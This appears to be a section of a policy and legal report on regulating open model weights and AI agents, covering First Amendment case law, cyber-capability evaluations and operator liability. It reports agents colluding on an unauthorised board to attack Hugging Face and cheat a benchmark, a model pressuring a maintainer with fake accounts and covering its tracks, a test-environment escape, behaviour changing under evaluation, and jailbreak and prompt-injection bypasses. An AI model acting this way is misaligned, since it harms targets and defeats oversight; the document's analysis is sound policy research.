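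An agent's decisions depend a good deal on choices its publishers made: how the developer trained the model, whether the framework makes the agent ask before it spends money or deletes a file, and what the agent can reach by default. These choices matter far more for an agent than for a mixer, whose users pick every transaction themselves. Yet a publisher who ships a framework with the sandbox off and no approval step may meet none of the four tests. A legislature that took its line between publishing and operating from money transmission law would need a separate rule to cover these design choices.

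## Whether publishing code and weights is protected speech

An American law on publishing code or weights must also comply with the First Amendment, which forbids the government to abridge the freedom of speech. If publishing a model is speech, requiring developers to get a licence first is a prior restraint, which lets the government stop speech before it happens. American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. They make no such presumption about rules on running an agent, which mostly regulate conduct. Judges could therefore push legislators towards something like Howard's position, whatever they think of his arguments.

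If a law restricts speech because of what it communicates, courts apply strict scrutiny, and the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. If a law has another aim and burdens speech only incidentally, courts apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires only a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression and a rule that does not burden much more speech than necessary. As Mark and Scher (2025) note in *Governing AI R&D*, the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether software is speech, so arguments on the question rely heavily on three appeals court cases from around 2000.

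### Three cases about code

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in an academic paper and in source code, and later added instructions in English. When he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish them, officials replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence for the paper, the code and the instructions. They later exempted the paper. The export rules treated putting encryption code on the internet as exporting it, although they generally let people print the same code in a book.

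In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled two to one for Bernstein. Judge Betty Fletcher reasoned that people write source code for other people to read, and that cryptographers use it to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that it was controlling what the code did, not the ideas it expressed. Fletcher replied that computers would soon respond to spoken commands too, and that this could not give officials the power to license speech. She also objected that officials could refuse a licence whenever they found an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They could also refer an application to the president, who had no deadline, and no court could review the outcome.

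Fletcher stressed that her ruling was narrow: she did not hold that all software is expressive, and she left open the status of object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Snuffle was also an easy case because it couldn't encrypt anything without an added component, and Bernstein had written it partly to show how absurd it was that the rules controlled encryption but not that component. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented, arguing that most people who obtain encryption code want to use it rather than discuss it. He considered exporting it conduct rather than speech, though he thought Bernstein might still have a claim about his own academic work.

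On 30 September 1999, the Ninth Circuit's chief judge withdrew the ruling, less than five months after it was issued, because a majority of the court's active judges had voted to rehear the case (*Daniel Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, 1999). According to law professor Rozenshtein's *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024), the State Department settled before the case was decided and let Bernstein post his work. Fletcher's opinion is therefore not binding, although other courts have often cited it.

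Peter Junger, who taught a course on computers and the law in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. Officials told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a licence, but would need one for an electronic version containing the code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. Courts then consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. The government would have to show that the harms were real and that its rule would directly reduce them. The court did not decide whether the government could show this, because the government had just amended the rules, and sent the case back to the lower court.

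The publisher lost the third case. Eric Corley ran *2600*, a magazine for hackers. In November 1999 he wrote an article for its website about DeCSS, a program that unlocks the encryption on DVDs, and posted the program with it as evidence. Film studios sued him under a 1998 copyright law that bans trafficking in such tools. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit agreed that code is speech when it tells a human reader something, even if it consists of ones and zeros. But code can also take effect at a single click, while a recipe has no effect until a cook reads it and decides to act. The judges found that the copyright law targeted only what the code does. They compared it to a ban on trafficking in skeleton keys, which would still be valid if some of the keys had slogans on them. They applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld an order that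 barred Corley from posting DeCSS or knowingly linking to it.

This case bears directly on whether a legislature may regulate release when it could regulate use. Congress could have limited punishment to people who unlocked DVDs without permission. The judges accepted that this was an alternative but held that intermediate scrutiny does not require Congress to choose the least restrictive one. They also quoted the trial judge, who observed that copyright owners could once trace pirated books to a printing press, whereas everyone who receives DeCSS can pass on a perfect copy. Supporters of release rules make much the same argument about model weights.

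DeCSS is an imperfect match for a language model, however. The copyright law covered tools designed, sold or mainly used for breaking digital locks, and a language model has many lawful uses. Corley also didn't need an official's permission to publish, and the studios had to persuade a judge to stop him.

### From readable code to billions of numbers

Rozenshtein argues that these cases do not protect the distribution of weights, because people use source code to explain ideas, while weights mainly tell a machine what to do. A programmer can see how a short program works by reading it, but even an expert learns almost nothing from a model's weights without running the model or analysing it by computer. In *Securing the Weights*, Trevino and Nikolich (2026) likewise conclude that distributing weights is conduct.

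Rozenshtein argues that a thing is not speech just because people can learn from it, borrowing an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. The best way to explain a new padlock may be to hand one over and let someone take it apart. If that made the padlock speech, almost everything would be speech, including robbing a bank to show how it is done.

Rozenshtein allows two exceptions. A restriction on weights might violate users' rights if it kept them from using models at all, although most people use models in the cloud and never need the weights. If someone published weights as a protest against AI regulation, the First Amendment would apply, but the government could still win under intermediate scrutiny.

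In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Rozenshtein also argue that weights do not carry a message from one person to another, because a machine produces them during training and nobody writes them. The three were defending SB 1047 against constitutional objections, though they disagreed about whether it was good policy.

The lawyer Paradis (2024) argues the opposite in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*. He reasons that a language model's training data consists of speech, and that people choose what goes into it and how much weight each part gets. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, the Supreme Court said that presenting a curated compilation of other people's speech is itself expressive. Paradis sees no reason why such a compilation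 should lose its protection when it is turned into numbers. He notes that nobody can read the marks on a CD either, and that the First Amendment protects music that has no literal meaning. He also argues that the weights contain a point of view, because a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained on MSNBC's.

Paradis limits his claim to language models, so it does not cover models of protein folding, for example. He also thinks the algorithms that run a language model deserve less protection than its weights, because the algorithms are instructions for doing something. Mark and Scher reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They think the First Amendment likely protects the algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss, but not the weights, which resemble the object code that Fletcher declined to rule on. In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*,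 which announces the same project, Mark (2025) calls the analysis a starting point for future work.

The argument that weights are not speech because people cannot read them is weaker than it first seems. The judges in Corley's case held that how easily people understand a work is irrelevant, and researchers can already extract some meaning from weights with the right tools. As those tools improve, if they do, it will become less true that no human can read weights. Kerr's padlock comparison would still be a good answer, though, because a machine does not become a message when people can learn something by studying it.

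How people use weights matters more. They download weights mainly to have the model act or generate text, and that text is usually new and chosen by nobody, unlike the recorded song that a CD player plays. Paradis concedes this difference between models and CDs but finds no precedent that makes it matter. No precedent extends protection to weights either. His argument is strongest when a developer curates the training data to express an outlook and a law targets that outlook. Even Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein agree that courts should strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government.

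### When the dangerous function is an answer

A court could avoid deciding what weights are by assuming that they have some protection and asking, as the judges did in Corley's case, whether the law targets what the weights do or what they express. That approach works well for a model that breaks into computers, but less well for one that explains how to make a virus, because its dangerous function is to tell a person something.

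Mark and Scher acknowledge that, because safety tests mostly examine text, a court might decide that a law requiring them restricts speech based on its content, and apply strict scrutiny. They think the government could still win. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let Congress forbid a group to train designated terrorist organisations in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. A rule covering only assistance with biological weapons would be easier to defend on this basis than one covering speculative dangers.

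Whether the First Amendment protects publishing a model depends largely on whether the model's answers are speech. Salib (2024) argues that they are not, because they express neither the developer's thoughts nor the user's. He still accepts that the First Amendment gives weaker protection when the government burdens speech by regulating the tools people use for it. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that AI output is speech, and that treating it as speech is better than letting the government decide what answers AI may give. If courts agree with Barthold, a rule that restricts a model's release because of its dangerous answers will need a stronger justification than one that restricts release because of its hacking ability.

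Research papers have much clearer protection than weights. To stop someone from publishing a paper on how to train a dangerous model, the government would have to show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. In 1979, a judge accepted such an argument and stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the design of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

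### Agent frameworks and running agents

An agent framework such as OpenClaw is much closer to Snuffle than to a file of weights. Programmers write it in a language that other programmers read, and they discuss and correct one another's changes in public. A law that made Maya get a licence before posting her framework on GitHub would therefore face the same objections that succeeded for Bernstein and Junger. Her case would be even stronger for any instructions to the model that she writes in plain English. Fletcher thought Bernstein's English instructions were, if anything, closer to the core of protected speech than his code. In *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, Frazier (2026) similarly warns that regulating the contents of documents that set a model's values raises First Amendment problems.

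Maya could still be regulated. A law requiring every framework to prompt its user before deleting files would target what the code does, so a court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny. The constitutional difference between frameworks and weights also suits most supporters of release rules, because their proposals don't cover frameworks.

Rules on running agents are less likely to violate free speech protections than rules on publishing code and weights. Fletcher contrasted the export rules with laws requiring building permits. An official might deny a permit to stop a hostile newspaper from building a printing plant, but such laws give officials few opportunities to censor anyone. Requiring registration for agents that shop or handle bank accounts looks much like requiring a building permit.

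In *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), the Second Circuit upheld a registration requirement for people who sold a program that signaled when to buy and sell currency futures. The sellers urged customers to follow the signals without second-guessing them. The court held that the government could require registration for that use because customers would be acting without their own judgment. An agent that places the orders itself leaves even less room for the customer's judgment.

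A registration law would be harder to defend if it covered agents that speak for their owners. Suppose Tom had to register before his agent could post his political opinions. The government would be licensing a way of speaking, and linking his name to the agent might burden his right to speak anonymously. A law that covered only purchases and account access would largely avoid these problems.

### How to build a licence that could survive

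Vagle (October 2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections either way. The classic list of these protections comes from a film censorship case.

Ronald Freedman showed a film called *Revenge at Daybreak* at his Baltimore theatre without first submitting it to Maryland's censors. The state admitted that it would have licensed the film, but a court convicted him for not asking. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the justices reversed his conviction. They allowed states to require advance submission of films, but only with these safeguards:

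1. The censor must go to court to stop a film, and must prove there that the Constitution does not protect it.
2. Any ban before the court rules must be brief, have a fixed limit and only preserve the existing situation.
3. The court must reach a final decision promptly.

Maryland's system had none of them. The exhibitor had to sue, the film stayed banned during the lawsuit, and the first court ruling took four months in the one case with a reported timetable. The U.S. Supreme Court worried that a censor, whose job is to censor, would be less sensitive to free expression than a judge. It also noted that an exhibitor might not care enough about any single film to pay for a long lawsuit. A volunteer might likewise not care enough about a hobby model, though a company that had spent millions on training would have more reason to sue.

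Judges still disagree about whether the government must always be the one to sue. Mark and Scher add to the list clear standards for granting or refusing a licence. They also note that courts might not require these procedures for a content-neutral rule on the time, place and manner of speech.

Under this approach, Congress would define in the statute which test results justify blocking a release. The developer of Alder, the hypothetical model that can coach a beginner through making a virus, would submit the weights and wait while the agency tested them. Within, say, 30 days, the agency would have to grant the licence or ask a judge to stop publication. The agency would have to prove its case, and the judge would have to rule by a fixed date. The developer of Birch, which writes scam emails about as well as existing models, would get a licence or at least a quick hearing.

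The American review of new models would need changes before Congress could safely make it compulsory for open weights. Its standard, "risk to national security", is undefined and probably too vague, since Fletcher called a similar standard in the export rules little better than no constraint at all. Secret tests would raise a related problem, because a developer cannot easily challenge a result it is not allowed to see.

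The safeguards carry a risk that Maryland's censors did not face. If a judge wrongly allowed a film, the state could still prosecute the exhibitor and stop later showings, but people would keep their copies of Alder after a mistaken release. The brief ban that the Supreme Court permits would give examiners some time, but judges would have to assess difficult and perhaps classified biology quickly, and an agency with the burden of proof would lose some close cases.

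Leaving the safeguards out could hurt the government more than including them. When the Ninth Circuit panel found the encryption rules unconstitutional, it refused to rewrite them line by line, so it left in place an order that also covered related devices and technology. A badly designed licensing law for weights could fail in the same way, possibly after developers and officials had relied on it for years. Vagle's approach therefore makes sense even for someone who thinks Rozenshtein is probably right.

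### What the answer would settle

If courts decide that weights are speech, legislators will still be able to regulate their release, but they will have to justify the rules more carefully. Corley lost even though the judges accepted that code can be speech. A developer's right to publish a model also would not give the person who downloads it a right to commit fraud with it. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argues that the First Amendment limits restrictions on using open models as well as publishing them. That is plausible when someone uses a model to write, but not when they use it to steal money.

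Mark and Scher conclude that even if courts decide weights are not speech, the government could not license them unless Congress passed a law giving an agency that power. Such a decision also wouldn't show that licensing is a good idea. Laws like SB 53, which make developers publish safety reports, raise a separate question about when the government may compel speech.

The First Amendment does not bind other governments. The EU protects freedom of expression in its Charter of Fundamental Rights but permits proportionate limits on it, and the AI Act sets conditions for releasing the most capable models. China goes much further. According to Paradis, its rules require AI systems to follow "socialist core values", and officials review a model's training data and its answers.

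American law can still matter when a model crosses a border. Fletcher held that cutting a speaker off from a foreign audience restricts the speaker's own freedom, so an American developer could challenge export controls on weights under the First Amendment. (*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that such controls can work, but only at the right chokepoints.) A Chinese laboratory with no presence in the United States would have a much weaker claim of its own. But in 1965 the Supreme Court upheld Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda by post, so if weights are speech, an American who wants to download Kimi K3 could challenge a ban on it.

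## Whether releasing weights adds danger that rules on operators cannot reach

In Peter Junger's encryption case, the Sixth Circuit wanted the government to show that the harms it feared were real and that its rule would reduce them. Dries Buytaert asks for much the same before a government may block a release. For model weights, both tests depend on marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond what closed models and other existing tools make possible. If a model explains how to pick a cheap lock and every library has a book on the subject, releasing the model adds almost no danger, even if burglars prefer the model to the book.

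Rules on operators can deal with part of the added danger, because most hospitals and hosting companies will obey them. The rest comes from people who ignore such rules and could not get the same help from a company that monitors its customers.

### What researchers concluded in 2024

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed six questions for assessing marginal risk, the risk that open models add. They ask what the threat is, how serious it already is without open models, what defences exist, what evidence shows that open models make it worse, how hard it would be to defend against the increase, and what the analyst is assuming. They reviewed research on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found most of it too incomplete to show how much risk open models added. In two worked examples, they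 judged the marginal risk low for finding software flaws automatically and considerable for making sexual images of real people without their consent.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on communications policy, came to a similar view in July 2024. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, found too little evidence either to justify restricting weights or to rule out restrictions later. It recommended that the government keep collecting evidence, compare it with set thresholds and be ready to act.

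The method is still sound, but the judgement about software flaws is out of date. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model still scored zero on a set of multi-stage attack scenarios from the security firm Irregular. Closed models began to solve some of them a few months later. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any, although it solved nothing on the firm's hardest set.

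The baseline for measuring added danger has also moved. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned them to perform malicious tasks and concluded that they were not substantially more dangerous than models people could already use. Transformer objects that this makes the decision depend on a baseline that keeps changing. DeepSeek and Alibaba released similar models within weeks, without comparable evaluations, and the next developer could count each of those as an existing model. If every new open model is 10% more dangerous than the best one before it, no single release adds much, but after ten of them the danger is about 2.6 times what it was at the start. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a given year, would avoid this drift, but it would also treat abilities that anyone can already download as danger added by the new model.

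### How far open models lag behind closed ones

Researchers estimate how much warning closed models give by taking an open model's score and finding how much earlier a closed model first scored as well.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how far open-weight models lag, using an index that puts general-purpose models from 2024 to 2026 on a common scale. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a cybersecurity index from the research group Epoch AI, which also has an index of general ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) sets its own tests. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it gave models 70 short security tasks and several "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to break through step by step. It used newer ranges for *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*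 (2026). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests both general and cybersecurity ability.

| Open model | Ability tested | Gap behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open models, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General | About 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Cybersecurity | About 4 months | CAISI |
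| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 months on short tasks, nearly 7 on ranges | AISI |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, weights November 2026 | General | 64 days when the weights came out, 93 days on 3 December | Raschka |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, weights November 2026 | Cybersecurity | About 5 months | AISI |

Barry's and Raschka's figures together suggest that open models lag further behind in hacking than in general ability. CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2, so the difference may come from the tests or from the particular models. The choice of test does affect the measured gap. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. One possible reason is that developers of open models tune them to the public tests.

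The gap also depends on the date of measurement. The same model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, went from 64 to 93 days behind in a month because nobody had released a better open model. Raschka also compares only models that the public can use. Leading labs have stronger private models, so they may see a danger earlier than his figures suggest, but this helps other defenders only if the labs tell them about it or give them access.

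AISI's figures are the best guide to any trend in cybersecurity because the same team produced them all. It estimated the gap at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, and in December it judged that the gap had stayed about the same.

### What the open models could do in tests

A gap in months shows how quickly an ability spreads, but to judge how much harm the ability could do, evaluators have to look at what a model achieves.

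CAISI and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to CAISI (2026), they gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside Google's Chrome browser. K3 never turned one into a complete takeover, whereas the best closed models managed 20 on average. They also tested it on a simulated company network, where the full attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models completed it in six and seven. The network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate way through. The evaluators concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself if told to and given initial access.

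This comparison understates what the release added for a criminal. The evaluators tested the American models with their safeguards off, an option ordinary customers don't have. K3 attempted every attack despite its own safeguards. A criminal would therefore be choosing between K3 and a stronger model that often refuses.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came next. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that, in Z.ai's published results, the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws and trailed only those two at exploiting them. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues' *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) found that it could build complete attacks, as Claude Mythos Preview could five months earlier. Simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of the simulated tests but never worked against Claude models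 with safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and wants mandatory testing, so they have reasons to stress the danger. But Epoch AI met no refusals from GLM-5.3 either, so Z.ai's staged release had not produced strong safeguards.

By December an open model had caught up with the closed models of June. One of AISI's new networks has defences such as live antivirus. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the full attack on it in 3 of 10 attempts and Claude Mythos 5 in 2, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. With so few attempts, that difference is too small to rank the two models, and neither got through the hardest network. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, adds that K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks and that each successful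 attack cost about $42.

Much less is publicly known about biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of the sensitive biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI, which placed the model a few months behind leading closed models. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer such questions than American models. These answers are dangerous only if they work, and neither result shows whether a beginner could use them to make a usable pathogen.

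The $42 cost of an attack will not stop many people, but the hardware needed to run the model still might. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Irregular. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would take up 1.4 terabytes, more than 40 times the memory that Hugging Face's guide required for a home agent. Most people who want to run K3 must therefore rent servers from companies that, as MacCarthy argues, the law can reach. That limit may not last. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less before. A person who only wants instructions for a weapon also needs far less computing power than one who wants to attack thousands of companies.

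### An illustration of the exposed period

AISI treats the gap as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers get a comparable open one. The following figures are an invented illustration of how much depends on its length. A closed model appears that can find a new kind of weakness. Defenders need *d* months to fix what it finds, and an open model with the same ability follows after *g* months. The period in which attackers have the open model and defenders have not finished is:

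exposed period = the larger of 0 and *d* − *g*

Suppose *d* is 5 months. If *g* is 3 months, roughly Raschka's figure for general ability, the exposed period is 2 months. If *g* is 6.5 months, the middle of Barry's range for cybersecurity, defenders finish six weeks early and there is no exposed period. Making the open developer wait two months would remove the exposure in the first case and achieve nothing in the second.

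In practice, defenders finish at different times. A large software company may fix a flaw in a week, but a hospital that uses its product may install the fix a year later, and the owner of an old router may never install it. Some victims are therefore exposed whatever *g* is. The sum also counts months rather than damage, so the result is the same for one attacker as for a thousand criminal gangs.

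It also assumes that only defenders benefit from the closed model in the meantime. Attackers who get past its safeguards or steal an account can use it before the weights are released, in which case the release adds less danger. Some defenders also get less of a head start than others. Fasano and colleagues report that the organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Those vulnerabilities still had to be fixed, and organisations outside the programme had to wait for others to fix them.

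Publishing a security fix before users receive it can help attackers. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 only the information available when Mozilla shipped each version of its Firefox browser, including fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model produced working attacks on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each and in at most two days. Developing the experiment had cost more than $100,000, and similar spending on Chrome produced no successful attack. The researchers advise developers to keep fixes private until they can deliver them, and to deliver them faster.

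Defenders must also start preparing again with every new closed model. If a jump in ability comes every three months, and defenders need five months for each and must deal with them one at a time, they will fall further behind each time. But open models can shorten *d*, because defenders can run them privately and without refusals.

The result changes most for biology, where Amodei thinks a defence against a new virus could take years. If *d* is 36 months, the exposed period is 33 months with the shorter gap and 29.5 with the longer one, so a few months' warning makes little difference. A short delay to a release may be enough for a model that finds software flaws, but not for one that teaches people to make a virus.

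### The incidents of 2026

The test results suggest that released weights add danger, but most of the agents known to have caused actual damage in 2026 ran on closed models.

The worst case was the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI models trying to cheat on a benchmark. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot", and California has sued the company over it.

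In the same month, during an AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. MacCarthy adds that it tried to cover its tracks when discovered. AISI reports that no harm resulted. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". AISI replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, although it often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, so their better behaviour may not carry over to ordinary use.

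The weights stayed private in both incidents, so keeping weights private does not guarantee safe operation. Each incident had an operator that regulators could name and question, which fits Howard's argument that rules should cover internal use. Neither incident is evidence that released weights are more dangerous.

These incidents are not much evidence that released weights are safe, either. Closed models were stronger for most of the year, so an attack that needed the highest ability would probably involve one. Few people outside a leading lab could have run 1,200 such agents at once. Closed models are also easier to observe. METR could count the agents because OpenAI had records of them. If a gang runs Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own machines, no vendor has a log, and the victim may never find out whether the gang used a model, or which one. A list of known incidents will therefore undercount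 cases involving open weights.

Anthropic's own account of the AISI test, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), explains that the model had internet access and that its cybersecurity safeguards were off. This was an unusual arrangement for a closed model, made for a test, but anyone who downloads an open model can set it up the same way. The incident suggests what could happen when people run equally capable open models without supervision, even if they mean no harm.

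Axios reported in August that researchers at the security company Dream had found that an automated attack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents. Such agents can run on closed models, though, so the attackers may not have used open weights. Kimi K3's escape from its test environment did involve open weights, but it did not lead to a break-in.

Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, treats warnings about open weights as predictions that events can refute. In early October, Lambert had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview's weights had come out in April, because GLM-5.3 had since reached the same level and little had changed. A flood of serious vulnerability disclosures followed, which people called "Black October". By the end of the month, Lambert was nervous about the argument but still largely stood by it, and thought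 "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software.

GLM-5.3 is an imperfect test of that argument because defenders had about four months with Mythos Preview before GLM-5.3 was released, and they used the time to find thousands of flaws. If GLM-5.3 had been released in April, they would have had no head start. The quiet weeks after its release could equally mean that the head start worked or that nobody needed one.

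### What would show that a release had crossed the threshold

Buytaert's threshold is catastrophic harm that a release makes much easier and that other safeguards cannot prevent in time. For biology, the best evidence before release would be a controlled trial like the one described for Alder, the hypothetical model that coaches beginners through making a virus. One group would use the model with its safeguards removed, and the other would have everything already available to the public, including closed models with their filters on. A good score on a written biology test would be much weaker evidence, because it measures the accuracy of the model's answers rather than what a beginner can do with them.

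For cyberattacks, evaluators would need to see a model repeatedly succeed against networks with alert defenders, particularly networks that run hospitals, power or water, where an attack could kill people or spread from one system to the next. Kimi K3.1 Pro's failure on AISI's hardest network is some evidence that it can't do this. Evaluators would also need to estimate how long hospitals and utilities take to install fixes, since a capable model does less damage once the flaws it can exploit are gone.

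Some evidence can come only after release. Investigators might find that people who had failed with closed models, or had never managed a serious attack before, carried one out with a downloaded model. Attacks might also rise sharply after the weights came out, rather than after a closed model first reached the same level, and mainly hit organisations that had not installed the security fixes. Either finding would separate the effect of publishing weights from that of general AI progress, which a simple count of attacks cannot do. It would come too late to stop that model's release, but it could justify blocking the next one.

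The evidence so far suggests that open weights give unsupervised attackers hacking abilities that closed models would often refuse to provide, and that rules on operators will miss many of those attackers. This adds to the danger, but nobody has publicly shown that the added danger is catastrophic. For biology, nobody has published the trial that would settle the question for any of these models. If, after Kimi K3.1 Pro has been available for a year, investigators who check which models attackers used have found no serious attacks that depended on it, Lambert's side of the argument will be much stronger.

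## Whether the people who run agents can be found and held liable

A rule on use may be ineffective against ordinary people as well as criminals. It works on someone like Tom, who runs an agent at home, only if he can be found, could have prevented the harm, and can pay for it.

### Finding the operator

In early February 2026 the security company SecurityScorecard searched the whole internet for OpenClaw control panels that strangers could reach. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* (2026) dates the original report to 9 February. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* says the company found 40,214 exposed instances at 28,663 internet addresses and linked 549 of the instances to earlier breaches. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that the addresses were in 76 countries and that attackers could have run their own commands on 12,812 of the instances.

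Reports differ on how many OpenClaw instances were vulnerable. Infosecurity Magazine gives 63%, but SecurityScorecard's own post, *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, gives 35.4%. The company updated its count every 15 minutes, so the figures may come from different times, or may count different kinds of flaw. The number of exposed machines rose after the first scan because new users kept arriving, whereas it usually falls as owners fix them. By August, *ASTELD* (2026) put the reported total at about 500,000, of which attackers could directly exploit more than 15,000.

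A scan like this produces addresses but doesn't give the owners' names. An internet provider or hosting company can often match an address to a customer, but it will normally want a legal order first, and a regulator has little power over providers in most of those 76 countries. A regulator could still ask providers to forward a warning to their customers, which would help careless owners without revealing who they are.

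The scan also misses anyone who has hidden the control panel properly, whether Tom or a competent fraudster. And the owner of an exposed agent may not be the person misusing it. An attacker who takes over an agent gains its access, so an investigator who traces an attack to Tom's address may have found another victim. SecurityScorecard warns that this abuse can look like the agent's normal activity.

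Finding the operator is much easier when an agent uses its owner's accounts. If an agent sends an insulting email from its owner's account, the recipient can see whose address it came from. Finding the operator is harder when an agent breaks into a computer system, because the agent has no reason to give its owner's name or any official identifier.

### Who could have prevented OpenClaw's failures

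*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) classified OpenClaw's security advisories, which are notices of software flaws. It counted 190 in a February snapshot and 470 by mid-April. About a quarter concerned the Gateway, the program that connects OpenClaw's parts, and another quarter concerned its links to chat apps. Each of 15 apps had separate code for checking whether a sender was trusted, often using identifying details that the sender could change. Another 77 advisories concerned the filter for shell commands. The filter identified forbidden commands by their text, so an attacker could get past it by writing the same command differently.

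Few people who run an agent at home could have found these flaws. The maintainers could prevent this kind of failure with the least effort, because they could fix each flaw once for everybody who installs updates. A model provider could do little about most of the flaws, because they were in code it did not write.

But advisories mostly describe faults in published code, so a study of them tends to trace problems to the publisher. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) also looked at how people set up their agents, using 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues. It collected 543 suggestions from users and developers for making OpenClaw safer and concluded that a secure installation needs several layers of defence.

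Responsibility for the sandbox is more evenly divided. Suwansathit and colleagues found that OpenClaw never enforced isolation itself, so the sandbox's strength depended on how someone had configured the underlying software. An expert operator could configure it safely in an afternoon, but *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) lists insecure defaults and excessive privileges first among its seven core risks. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University told Goldman (2026), in *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents*, that most average users are unlikely to fully understand the security problems. For them, a safer default from the maintainers would take less effort than thousands of separate attempts to learn about containers. Responsibility for the exposed control panels is similarly divided, except that an operator who gets a clear warning can usually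 close the panel quickly.

In one attack, someone hid malicious instructions in a skill, OpenClaw's name for an add-on that the model reads. The attack never passed through the command filter. The registry could have stopped it most easily, by removing the skill. A company hosting the model might also have noticed the instructions, because they were in the text it received.

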